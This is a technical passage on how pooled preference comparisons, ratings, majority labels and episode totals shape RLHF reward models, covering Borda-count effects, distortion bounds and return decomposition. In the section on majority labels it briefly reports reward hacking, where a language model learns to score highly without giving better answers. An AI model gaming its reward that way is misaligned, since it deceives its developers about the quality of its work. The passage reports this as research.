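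The proof assumes unlimited data and that each response's score can vary independently. In a real reward model, the scores depend on shared parameters, so the guarantee can fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a linear function of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count and the mean reward produce the same order if annotators' deviations from each response's mean reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. That distribution must also meet a mild technical requirement, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. The condition fails in the three-response example because annotators disagree about A but agree about B and C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders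 can differ even when a majority prefers the response with the higher mean reward in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean rewards from pooled comparisons alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why pooled comparisons lose the strength of preferences. If each annotator always chooses the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. An annotator's favourite response gets the same percentile whether they value it slightly or vastly more than the others. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the poorer minority. Its mean utility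 is high, but its Borda count is low, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

They tested the theorem on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the mean utility still equalled the number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from the mean utility.

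Pooling judgments made under different instructions has a similar effect to pooling judgments from different people. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the helpfulness model in 52.4% and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model predicted helpfulness judgments with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. These results are consistent with the Borda theorem but don't test it directly, because almost any compromise between the two halves would give intermediate numbers.

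Annotators, like voters under the Borda count, can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the three-response example, an annotator who loves A would help it by claiming to prefer C to B, since that lowers B's average.

### Dependence on the alternatives

The mean reward of a response depends only on that response, whereas its Borda count also depends on its competitors. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the ranking can be. Two equally large groups of users assign these rewards:

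| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest mean. The Borda count also puts response 2 ahead of response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two split the rest equally. Raising response 3's share to 4% puts response 1 ahead of response 2. More data cannot help, because the ranking changes even when the true win rates are known exactly.

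The ranking also depends on how consistently annotators choose. With all three alternatives equally common, response 1 leads response 2. If annotators choose more randomly, so that a gap of 2 has the effect a gap of 1 had, response 2 regains the lead. Noisier choices bring the ranking closer to the mean here because they keep the gaps on the straighter part of the sigmoid.

A second example concerns the length of summaries. One group of users gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second group gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. A third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. If the groups are equally large, short and long summaries each have a mean reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this effect "mediocrity promotion". Medium summaries win only 50.3% of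 comparisons against either alternative, which corresponds to a gap of 0.01 in learned reward. That would hardly affect the final language model unless training pushed very hard towards high reward. If users always chose the length they preferred, medium summaries would win two thirds of the time, and the effect would be substantial.

To see how often such cases arise with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the reward of each answer for groups of respondents, then calculated Borda counts with the answers sampled in different proportions. For 306 questions, or 20%, the ranking could change when the answers were sampled unequally, and for 136 of these the top answer could change. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

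For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers grouped respondents as Republican, Democratic or neither. The Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. The mean reward was highest for "not at all likely". The third answer also lost first place after a modest change in the mixture of alternatives.

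The Pew figures show that sampling can matter for realistic divisions of opinion, but they do not measure how often it matters for chatbots. Respondents each picked one answer and never compared pairs, so the rewards depend on an assumed model of choice. For 80% of the questions, no mixture of the available answers changed the ranking.

For chatbots, the mixture of alternatives depends mostly on how the developer happened to generate the responses. A language model often words the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that each near-copy counts as another competitor, so a common answer has extra influence on the Borda counts of all the others. The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between answers from two anonymous language models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion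 of AI Alignment*, note that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could affect the ranking.

### Worst-case losses and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues use a quantity called distortion to measure how much pooling can reduce utility. Distortion is the mean utility of the best possible outcome divided by the mean utility that a training method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. A method with a distortion of 2 can end up with half the mean utility that was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers A to B with probability σ(β × the difference in utility), so a higher β means more consistent choices. If someone picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

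When each person supplies one comparison and there are many options, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is 2.34 for a β of 4.6. The expression is the slope of the sigmoid at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β, so it measures how far the sigmoid departs from a straight line over the relevant range. For a straight line it would be 1.

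The proof uses a population in which a small minority gives one special option a utility of 1 and all others 0. The majority gives the special option 0 and each of the others a small positive utility. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every option wins exactly half of its comparisons. It is then impossible to tell from the data which option is special, although its mean utility is higher than the others' by the factor above.

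Standard training does worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far the final language model can move from its starting point, it always produces the response with the highest Borda count. The distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. For large β, the distortion is at least roughly β.

Developers normally keep the final model close to its starting point, and under that constraint the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. In the example behind this result, one of three responses appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never produces it, so the constraint effectively limits the final model to the other two. The reward model learns the scores of those two almost entirely from comparisons with the first response, and can rank them in the wrong order. If the developer does not draw the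 two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper limit. These results describe the worst case over populations and sampling schemes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing responses with certain probabilities, that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. It doesn't use scores. If one response wins a majority against every other, and the policy doesn't have to stay near the starting model, the policy always chooses that response. If three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal majorities, it chooses each a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, with or without the constraint to stay near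 the starting model and however the developer samples the pairs.

The guarantee does not ensure that Nash learning chooses the response with the highest mean reward. It would do so in the three-response example, choosing A, which standard training ranks second. But in the case with gaps of 6, −1.5 and −1.5, it would choose B, as standard training does, because B wins 54.6% of the comparisons. It would also choose medium-length summaries. Nash learning removes the errors caused by forcing inconsistent comparisons onto one scale, but it starts from the same pooled shares, in which the sigmoid has compressed the strong preferences.

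A model can also meet a guarantee for the whole population while serving some groups poorly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that achieves the same optimal bound for many overlapping groups at once, again using one comparison per person. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds, so real preferences may cause much less distortion than the ones constructed for worst-case examples. The method requires each user's group memberships during training and use, and it gives different users different responses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for alignment in proportion to the population's preferences, on the grounds that a single winning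 response cannot represent people who are divided.

### Whether the Borda count is a reasonable rule

These results count as errors only if the developer wants the mean reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, so a response that most people find fairly good beats one that some love and others hate. This may suit a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. The traditional objection is that the rule favours bland options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, apart from any deliberate safety training, why some language models feel like "the safe average".

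The mean reward has the opposite weakness: it gives great weight to extreme preferences. With gaps of 6, −1.5 and −1.5, one person outweighs the other two. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Sometimes, though, the extreme preference deserves protection. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one response and the other 10% find it deeply offensive. The mean reward favors the response the minority prefers, while the Borda count favors the majority's choice. The arithmetic is the same whether the minority has a serious grievance or is fanatical, so choosing between the two rules requires a moral argument.

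The mean also depends on numbers that are hard to estimate from people's choices. A person with a gap of 6 picks A 99.75% of the time, and a person with a gap of 9 picks it 99.99% of the time. Telling them apart would take hundreds of repeated comparisons, yet replacing the first with the second raises the mean gap of three annotators by 1.

Shirali and colleagues argue that the mean is the natural choice among rules that combine people's rewards for each response separately. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change their choices, so it shouldn't change how a rule ranks the responses. Under weak conditions, the only rules of this kind that meet that requirement are weighted sums of people's rewards, and equal weights give the mean. The Borda count also meets the requirement, but it scores each response by comparing it with the others, so it doesn't treat responses separately.

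Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend standard training on different grounds. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded share of people who prefer a given response is either 0 or 1. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data gives the highest score to any response that beats every other by majority, which the Borda count does not guarantee in general. However, this majority is counted from the recorded labels, so for each pair it is one person's opinion. The result leaves open whether those labels represent a divided population.

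The defence of the Borda count is weakest where the alternatives are arbitrary. Election officials set the list of candidates before anyone votes, whereas a reward model's alternatives are whatever responses the language model generated. A developer who wants broadly acceptable responses still has to decide which alternatives those responses should be preferred to and how often each alternative should appear.

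## Averaged ratings and majority labels

Ratings avoid the compression that distorts pooled comparisons. If an annotator scores response A at 5 and response B at 2, the average includes the full 3-point difference. A developer who wants the mean rating can therefore get it exactly. Bias returns if the rating scale distorts how much people value a response, if people use the scale differently, or if the developer discards some ratings before averaging. Replacing the votes with a majority label exaggerates reward gaps, whereas pooling comparisons usually shrinks them.

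### Why the mean rating has no Jensen gap

Fitting ratings by least squares gives each response its mean rating. Averaging is linear, so the Jensen gap is zero however much the annotators disagree. If the annotators with gaps of 4 and −1 had reported those gaps in rating points, the learned gap would be the true mean, 1.5, instead of the 0.51 learned from pooled comparisons.

Least squares also fixes the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (*Poolwise*, 2026) tested whether this matters when a developer uses a reward model to pick good training examples from many prompts. They split the squared error into one part for differences within a prompt and another for the prompt's mean rating, then trained some models without the second part. When each model kept its top 30% of responses, the larger models trained on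 both parts chose responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The models trained without the prompt means were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer relying on the usual accuracy test would have picked a model that was worse at selecting training examples.

### Ratings on a bounded scale

A person who already gives a good response 5 out of 5 has no higher score for an excellent one. A simple way to model this is to suppose that people place a value u on each response, with no upper or lower limit, and report

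rating = 1 + 4σ(u)

Because of the sigmoid's shape, a response's average rating falls when raters disagree about how good it is and rises when they disagree about how bad it is. In the invented example below, two groups of equal size rate two responses.

| Response | Values in the two groups | Mean value | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and −1 | 1.5 | 4.93 and 2.08 | 3.50 |
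| B | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3.92 and 3.92 | 3.92 |

The averaged ratings put B first, although A has the higher mean value. This ranking is wrong only if the developer uses the ratings as a proxy for an underlying value, rather than caring about the ratings themselves. The sigmoid is also an assumption, and the real curve could differ between people.

Real ratings cluster at the top of the scale. In SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries, 89% of consistency scores and 88% of fluency scores are 5 out of 5, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA dataset of rated chatbot responses, coherence averages 3.64 on a scale with a maximum of 4. The team concluded that coherent writing was no longer a challenge for the stronger language models. That may be right, but a scale whose maximum is too low to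 separate good responses from better ones would produce the same scores.

### Different uses of the same scale

Some people are generous raters, and some spread their scores more widely than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes both habits with a straight line for each annotator:

rating = slope × reward + offset + random error

Raj fitted these lines to PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's other scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody. Fitting a separate line for each of 1,394 people, pulled part of the way towards the average line, reduced this error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points. Knowing people's backgrounds would not have helped much. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was clearly related to how people used the scale, and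 it explained about 2% of the variation.

Offsets cancel when the same people rate both responses, because a generous annotator adds the same amount to both scores. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, partly for this reason. When different people rate the two responses, the one with the more generous annotators scores too high relative to the other.

An annotator's slope, the change in their rating per unit of reward, does not cancel when one rating is subtracted from another. The average difference in ratings is the mean slope times the mean reward gap, plus the covariance between slope and gap. Suppose one annotator prefers A by 1 and has a slope of 2, while two others prefer B by 1 and have slopes of 0.5. The mean gap favours B by 0.33. The rating differences are +2, −0.5 and −0.5, so the averaged ratings favour A by 0.33 because the first annotator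 uses more of the scale.

In PRISM, slopes seem to matter less than offsets. Much of Raj's improvement remained after he shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses, and only the offsets can explain what remained. The 8.6% also doesn't measure curvature, because a straight line cannot represent the ceiling effect.

Ratings can also differ between teams of annotators. Two companies supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's later set of comparisons. Annotators from one company judged the general, science and coding prompts and mostly called one response "better", while those from the other judged the multilingual prompts and mostly gave answers near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced responses of more similar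 quality. In either case, a reward model trained on these preference strengths would learn smaller reward gaps between responses in multilingual conversations, but those smaller gaps would be justified only if the prompts were easier.

### Ratings discarded before averaging

HelpSteer2, released in June 2024, also established a filtering routine that was reused in later datasets. Three annotators rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most. Its contractor removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, and the team then dropped the responses whose remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

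Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise. The team chose the 2-point limit as a compromise because people can disagree for subjective reasons as well as because they misunderstood the task.

The average of the three closest ratings is not a linear function of all five, so it can be far from the mean. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, five annotators rated the blunt response 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the gentle response 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The means are 3.4 and 3.2, but the three closest ratings average 4.33 and 3, so filtering increases the gap from 0.2 to 1.33. If one annotator had given the blunt response 3 instead of 4, its mean would have fallen by only 0.2. But its three closest ratings would then have been 3, 2 and 2, which average 2.33,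 and the gentle response would have scored higher after filtering. Small changes can have large effects because the filter keeps only the tightest cluster and discards the other ratings.

The comparison datasets that followed, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, kept the same rule. Wang and colleagues report that filtering raised agreement to 0.84 for HelpSteer2-Preference. Such figures are little guide to how far people agreed before filtering. Wang, He and colleagues found in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that, with the missing ratings restored, 43% of HelpSteer2's responses have helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24% have both low and high ratings.

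Some newer datasets preserve disagreement among annotators. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgments of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about responses of similar overall quality.

### Majority labels exaggerate gaps

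A majority label applies a steep curve to the share of annotators who prefer a response. With an odd number m of annotators who each choose A with probability p, the majority is A with probability

P = sum over k > m/2 of C(m, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k annotators out of m. For five annotators and p = 0.6, the chances of three, four and five votes for A are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. Now imagine many similar pairs, each with its own panel of five. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority labels sees A win 68.3% of the time and learns a gap of 0.77, when the annotators' own choices imply 0.41. Larger panels make the error worse:

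| Annotators per pair | Share of majority labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 1.71 |

As the panel grows, the curve approaches a step: every label is A if p is even slightly above one half.

If annotators also differ in their reward gaps, pooling compresses the gap and the majority label then exaggerates the compressed value. With gaps of 4 and −1, whose mean is 1.5, majority labels from random panels of five give 0.97, panels of 11 give 1.43 and panels of 13 give 1.56. The two errors nearly cancel at 11 or 13 by coincidence. With gaps of 6, −1.5 and −1.5, pooling already reverses the preference, and majority labels from panels of five strengthen the reversal from −0.18 to −0.35.

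*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) gives the general theory for models whose score is a linear function of the input. If each example has m labels and annotators choose according to the sigmoid, a model trained on every label recovers the correct scale, while the scale of a model trained on majority labels grows roughly with the square root of m. The error variance in the model's direction, which determines how it ranks options, also falls more slowly with majority labels, in proportion to 1/√m rather than 1/m, because a majority label is informative mainly when the vote is close.

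Cheng and colleagues' theory also provides the best argument for majority labels. If the assumed choice curve is wrong, extra labels per example eventually stop improving a model trained on all of them, while a model trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly, because a majority label only has to identify the right winner, not the right probability. However, the theory assumes that all annotators share the same underlying ranking and differ only in how reliably they follow it. The argument therefore applies when annotators make mistakes on a question with a right answer, such as a sum, but not when they have different preferences.

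*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with vote shares in chatbot reward models. Majority labels produced larger reward gaps. With training data from MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% with majority labels and 71.7% with vote shares. But on a separate benchmark of human preferences, majority labels raised the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.236 to 0.295. The majority-label model was so overconfident that it did worse than a model that always predicted 50%, which would score 0.25. In reinforcement learning, the majority-label reward soon led to reward hacking, in which a language model finds ways to score highly without giving better answers.

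### Contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score contested pairs less decisively than pairs annotators agreed on. They obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

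Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. The researchers read samples from both datasets and found that verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The average gaps on HelpSteer2, for a model trained by least squares on the aggregated ratings, were:

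| Type of pair | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The model's score gap between the two responses was 85% as large for the most divisive pairs as for agreed pairs. Small gaps also failed to identify disagreement. The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without strong disagreement. Every model with a single score per response had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

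Some of the exaggeration came from aggregation. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the chosen response a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for a model trained on every annotator's choice. For least squares on HelpSteer2, the gap on pairs where annotators agreed was 1.57 with aggregated ratings and 0.68 with all individual ratings. Averaging alone should not cause this difference, because separate ratings and their mean have the same least-squares fit. A likely reason is that the aggregated ratings left out dissenting annotators, although the two models also trained on different numbers of examples.

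However, training on every label did not make contested pairs recognisable. On MultiPref, the AUROC for Bradley-Terry models was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.48 with majority labels and 0.49 with all labels. A single reward gap cannot distinguish two responses that everyone finds equally good from two that divide people evenly, because the gap should be near zero in both cases.

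The same problem affects language models used as judges in place of people. A judge using Chatbot Arena's instructions named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on, compared with 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict how much annotators' opinions vary. One type predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and another predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5. Their AUROC for spotting contested pairs was between 0.58 and 0.65, which is better than guessing but would still miss many disagreements. Both types picked the preferred response about as accurately as ordinary reward models.

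Comparisons alone cannot determine how widely opinions of a response vary. In the usual model, where opinions follow a normal distribution, the probability of preferring A depends on the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation therefore leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two coarse labels per response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, remove the ambiguity. For example, if "acceptable" starts at a value of 2 and "good" at 4, a response that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good must have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.

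In their experiments, models trained with these extra labels usually beat ordinary ones, reaching 82.1% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. But the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may reflect what those models had learned. The predicted spread also may not match human disagreement.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues trained a model that draws many possible scores for each response, without restricting the shape of their distribution. They compared the scores with HelpSteer2's individual ratings. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution. For correctness, the baseline did slightly better on two of the three measures. The model predicted separate clusters of opinion for 63% of responses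 that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other.

Outside reward modelling, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between the predicted and actual variance of ratings on three datasets. The models also underestimated the difference between items that people agreed on and items that divided them. Predicting the variance directly encouraged models to fit noise, and predicting the full distribution of ratings worked better.

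### A second curve in policy training

Even a reward model that has learned the mean reward perfectly leads to another curve in the reinforcement-learning step. If developers keep the language model close to its starting point with a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. The exponential magnifies differences in reward, so averaging people's rewards before this step has a different result from averaging their policies after it.

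For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model chooses each of three responses equally often. One group assigns them rewards of 4, 0 and 2.5, and an equally large group assigns 0, 4 and 2.5. The third response is a compromise that both groups like fairly well.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the first group | 95% | 0.03% | 5% |
| Trained for the second group | 0.03% | 95% | 5% |
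| Equal mix of these two policies | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Trained on the averaged reward | 21% | 21% | 58% |

The averaged rewards are 2, 2 and 2.5, so the compromise ranks highest. Averaging rewards has the same effect as multiplying the two groups' probabilities for each response, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A response that either group's policy almost never gives therefore gets a low probability. With a penalty weight of 5, the exponential is nearly linear over this range, so the two methods almost agree. The compromise gets 36% under the averaged reward and 34% in the mix.

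Training on the averaged reward suits a developer who must give everyone the same policy and wants the highest mean reward after the penalty. In the example, this gives a mean reward of 2.29, compared with 2.02 for the mix. The mix suits a developer who wants each group's favourite to appear in proportion to the group's size, even though users will often get the other group's favourite. If the developer knows which group each user belongs to, separate policies do much better than either, with a mean reward of 3.93.

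A controlled experiment in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* supports the same conclusion. Separating the preference groups during reward learning raised overall alignment accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

### The case for averaging

Developers average judgments mainly to reduce random error. If the annotators' errors are independent and each has variance v, the average of m ratings has variance

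Var(average rating) = v/m

Four annotators therefore halve the typical error of one, and 16 reduce it to a quarter.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Confidence* that the share of m randomly chosen annotators who prefer a response is an unbiased estimate of the population share, with a variance that falls as 1/m. When 60% of the population prefers A, the estimate from five annotators has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so a 3-to-2 vote is weak evidence about public opinion. If the developer only wants to know which response is more popular, a majority label from five annotators helps a little, because it would favor B 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single annotator.

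Averaging cannot remove errors that annotators share, such as a false belief that most of them hold. If each annotator's error has variance v and any two annotators' errors have correlation c, the error of an average over m annotators has variance v(c + (1 − c)/m). With a correlation of 0.2, averaging five annotators reduces the variance to 36% of v, and no number of annotators can reduce it below 20%.

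HelpSteer2's results suggest that averaging several ratings per response can improve a reward model. Its predecessor, HelpSteer, had one annotator per response. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. Averaging accounts for only part of the improvement, because HelpSteer2 also had responses from better language models, clearer guidelines and heavy filtering.

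A developer can get this benefit without averaging before training, because least squares reaches the same mean from separate ratings. Spreading the judgments over more examples may also be better. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer a response, distributing 50,000 judgments in two ways. The best model's average squared error was 0.076 with one judgment on each of 50,000 pairs, and 0.097 with ten judgments on each of 5,000 pairs. However, the two models used different training methods, and the annotators were personas played by Google's Gemini, so the result is only a rough guide to allocating a budget for human judgments.

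## Learning moment-by-moment rewards from episode totals

We assume for now that an episode's score is the exact sum of its moments' rewards, although people often judge episodes in other ways. A sum creates no Jensen gap, but many different sets of turn rewards can add up to the same total, such as the 4 for the electricity conversation. Episodes with a different mix of moments can supply the missing information.

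### Two episodes with different compositions

Suppose every turn is either helpful or filler, and each kind is worth the same wherever it occurs. One five-turn episode has 2 helpful turns, 3 filler turns and a total of 4. Another has 1 helpful turn, 4 filler turns and a total of 2. If h and f are the two rewards, then

2h + 3f = 4

h + 4f = 2

The only solution is h = 2 and f = 0, which is also the least-squares fit because it leaves no error.

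Spreading each episode's total evenly over its turns gives each turn 0.8 in the first episode and 0.4 in the second, so helpful turns average 0.67 and filler turns 0.57. The learned difference is 0.10 instead of 2, because filler turns get part of the credit for helpful turns in the same episode. Used as rewards, these averages also fail to reproduce the totals, predicting 3.05 and 2.95 for episodes that scored 4 and 2.

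More episodes of the same two kinds would not reduce this bias. When all episodes have the same length, spreading each episode's total evenly over its turns multiplies the true difference by the share of the variance in turn type that lies between episodes. The proportion of helpful turns has a variance of 0.01 between these two episodes, and the average variance within them is 0.20, so the multiplier is 0.01/0.21, or 1/21.

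Regression needs variation between episodes too. If every episode had 2 helpful and 3 filler turns, rewards of −1 and 2 would fit a total of 4 as well as rewards of 2 and 0 do. But a little variation makes the regression imprecise, not biased. If the totals contain independent random errors with variance v, the estimate of h − f from N episodes of equal length has variance

v / (N × variance of the number of helpful turns)

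If half the episodes have one helpful turn and half have two, the variance in the number of helpful turns per episode is 0.25. If half have none and half have five, the variance is 6.25, and the developer needs only one twenty-fifth as many episodes for the same precision. Learning from label proportions, which trains a classifier on the share of each class in a group, similarly depends on those shares varying between groups.

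### Return decomposition

A real reward model doesn't sort turns into two types. It scores each turn from the text and its context, and the developer can train it so that the scores in an episode add up to the total. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the total the return, and this method return decomposition. For an episode with return R and T turns, the loss is

loss = (R − sum of r(t) over all T turns)²

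where r(t) is the score of turn t.

For a long episode, the network has to score every turn to use a single label. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduced this cost by scoring only K randomly chosen turns and scaling up their sum:

loss = (R − (T/K) × sum of r(t) over the K chosen turns)²

The scaled sum is correct on average, but it changes with the choice of turns, and squaring the error penalises that variation. Ren and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals the ordinary loss plus

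T² × (variance of the rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

The extra term penalises the model for giving different rewards to turns in the same episode. It disappears when K = T. It is largest when K = 1, where the best-fitting rewards are the ones from even spreading. In the two-episode example, the answer moves from one extreme to the other as K grows:

| Turns scored per episode (K) | Helpful turn | Filler turn | Difference |
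|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

This bias can still be worth accepting. Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, with one total for each episode. Many sets of step rewards fit so few totals, and the penalty favours the smooth ones. With K set to 64, the robots generally learned faster and moved better than when each total was spread evenly across the steps. In most tasks they also did better than without the penalty. Raising K usually helped, but the gains beyond 64 were mostly marginal.

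The totals in these experiments were exact sums of the simulator's step rewards, which human scores are unlikely to be. The researchers also judged each method by how well the robots performed, so the results don't show how accurately the method recovered the reward of any one step.

Return decomposition gives each step a single number, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, give each step a normal distribution instead, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s that depend on the step. During training, the method draws random rewards for all the other steps in an episode and subtracts them from the total. It treats the remainder, x, as an observation of the one step left out, with the loss

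log s + (x − μ)² / (2s²)

A larger s reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the first term, so the best s equals the size of the error. If s is fixed at 1 and the random draws are left out, the method becomes ordinary return decomposition. Xiao and Jiao report faster learning and better policies on simulated control tasks.

The model still estimates uncertainty only from totals. If an episode's total is 4 and the predicted means add up to 3, every step has the same leftover error of 1, apart from the random draws. So the model can learn that one kind of step is unpredictable only if that kind is more common in episodes whose totals it predicts badly.

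### One comparison per episode

Annotators may compare two episodes instead of scoring them. The reward gap is then the difference between the two totals, which can be large. With a gap of 10, an annotator picks the worse episode about once in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand labels for such a pair would all agree 96% of the time, and a larger estimated gap would then always fit them better.

If a choice is made with probability p, one label carries p(1 − p) units of information about the gap. This is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so a developer would need about 20 labels to estimate the first gap with a standard error of 0.5 and about 88,000 to estimate the second.

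Whole-episode comparisons are not always worse, though. Suppose one assistant is better than another by the same amount on each of ten turns, and the developer can pay for either one comparison of the whole episodes or ten comparisons of single turns. The total gap is ten times the gap per turn, so the whole-episode label carries 100 × p(1 − p) units of information about the gap per turn.

| Gap per turn | Total gap | Information from one whole-episode comparison | Information from ten single-turn comparisons |
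|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
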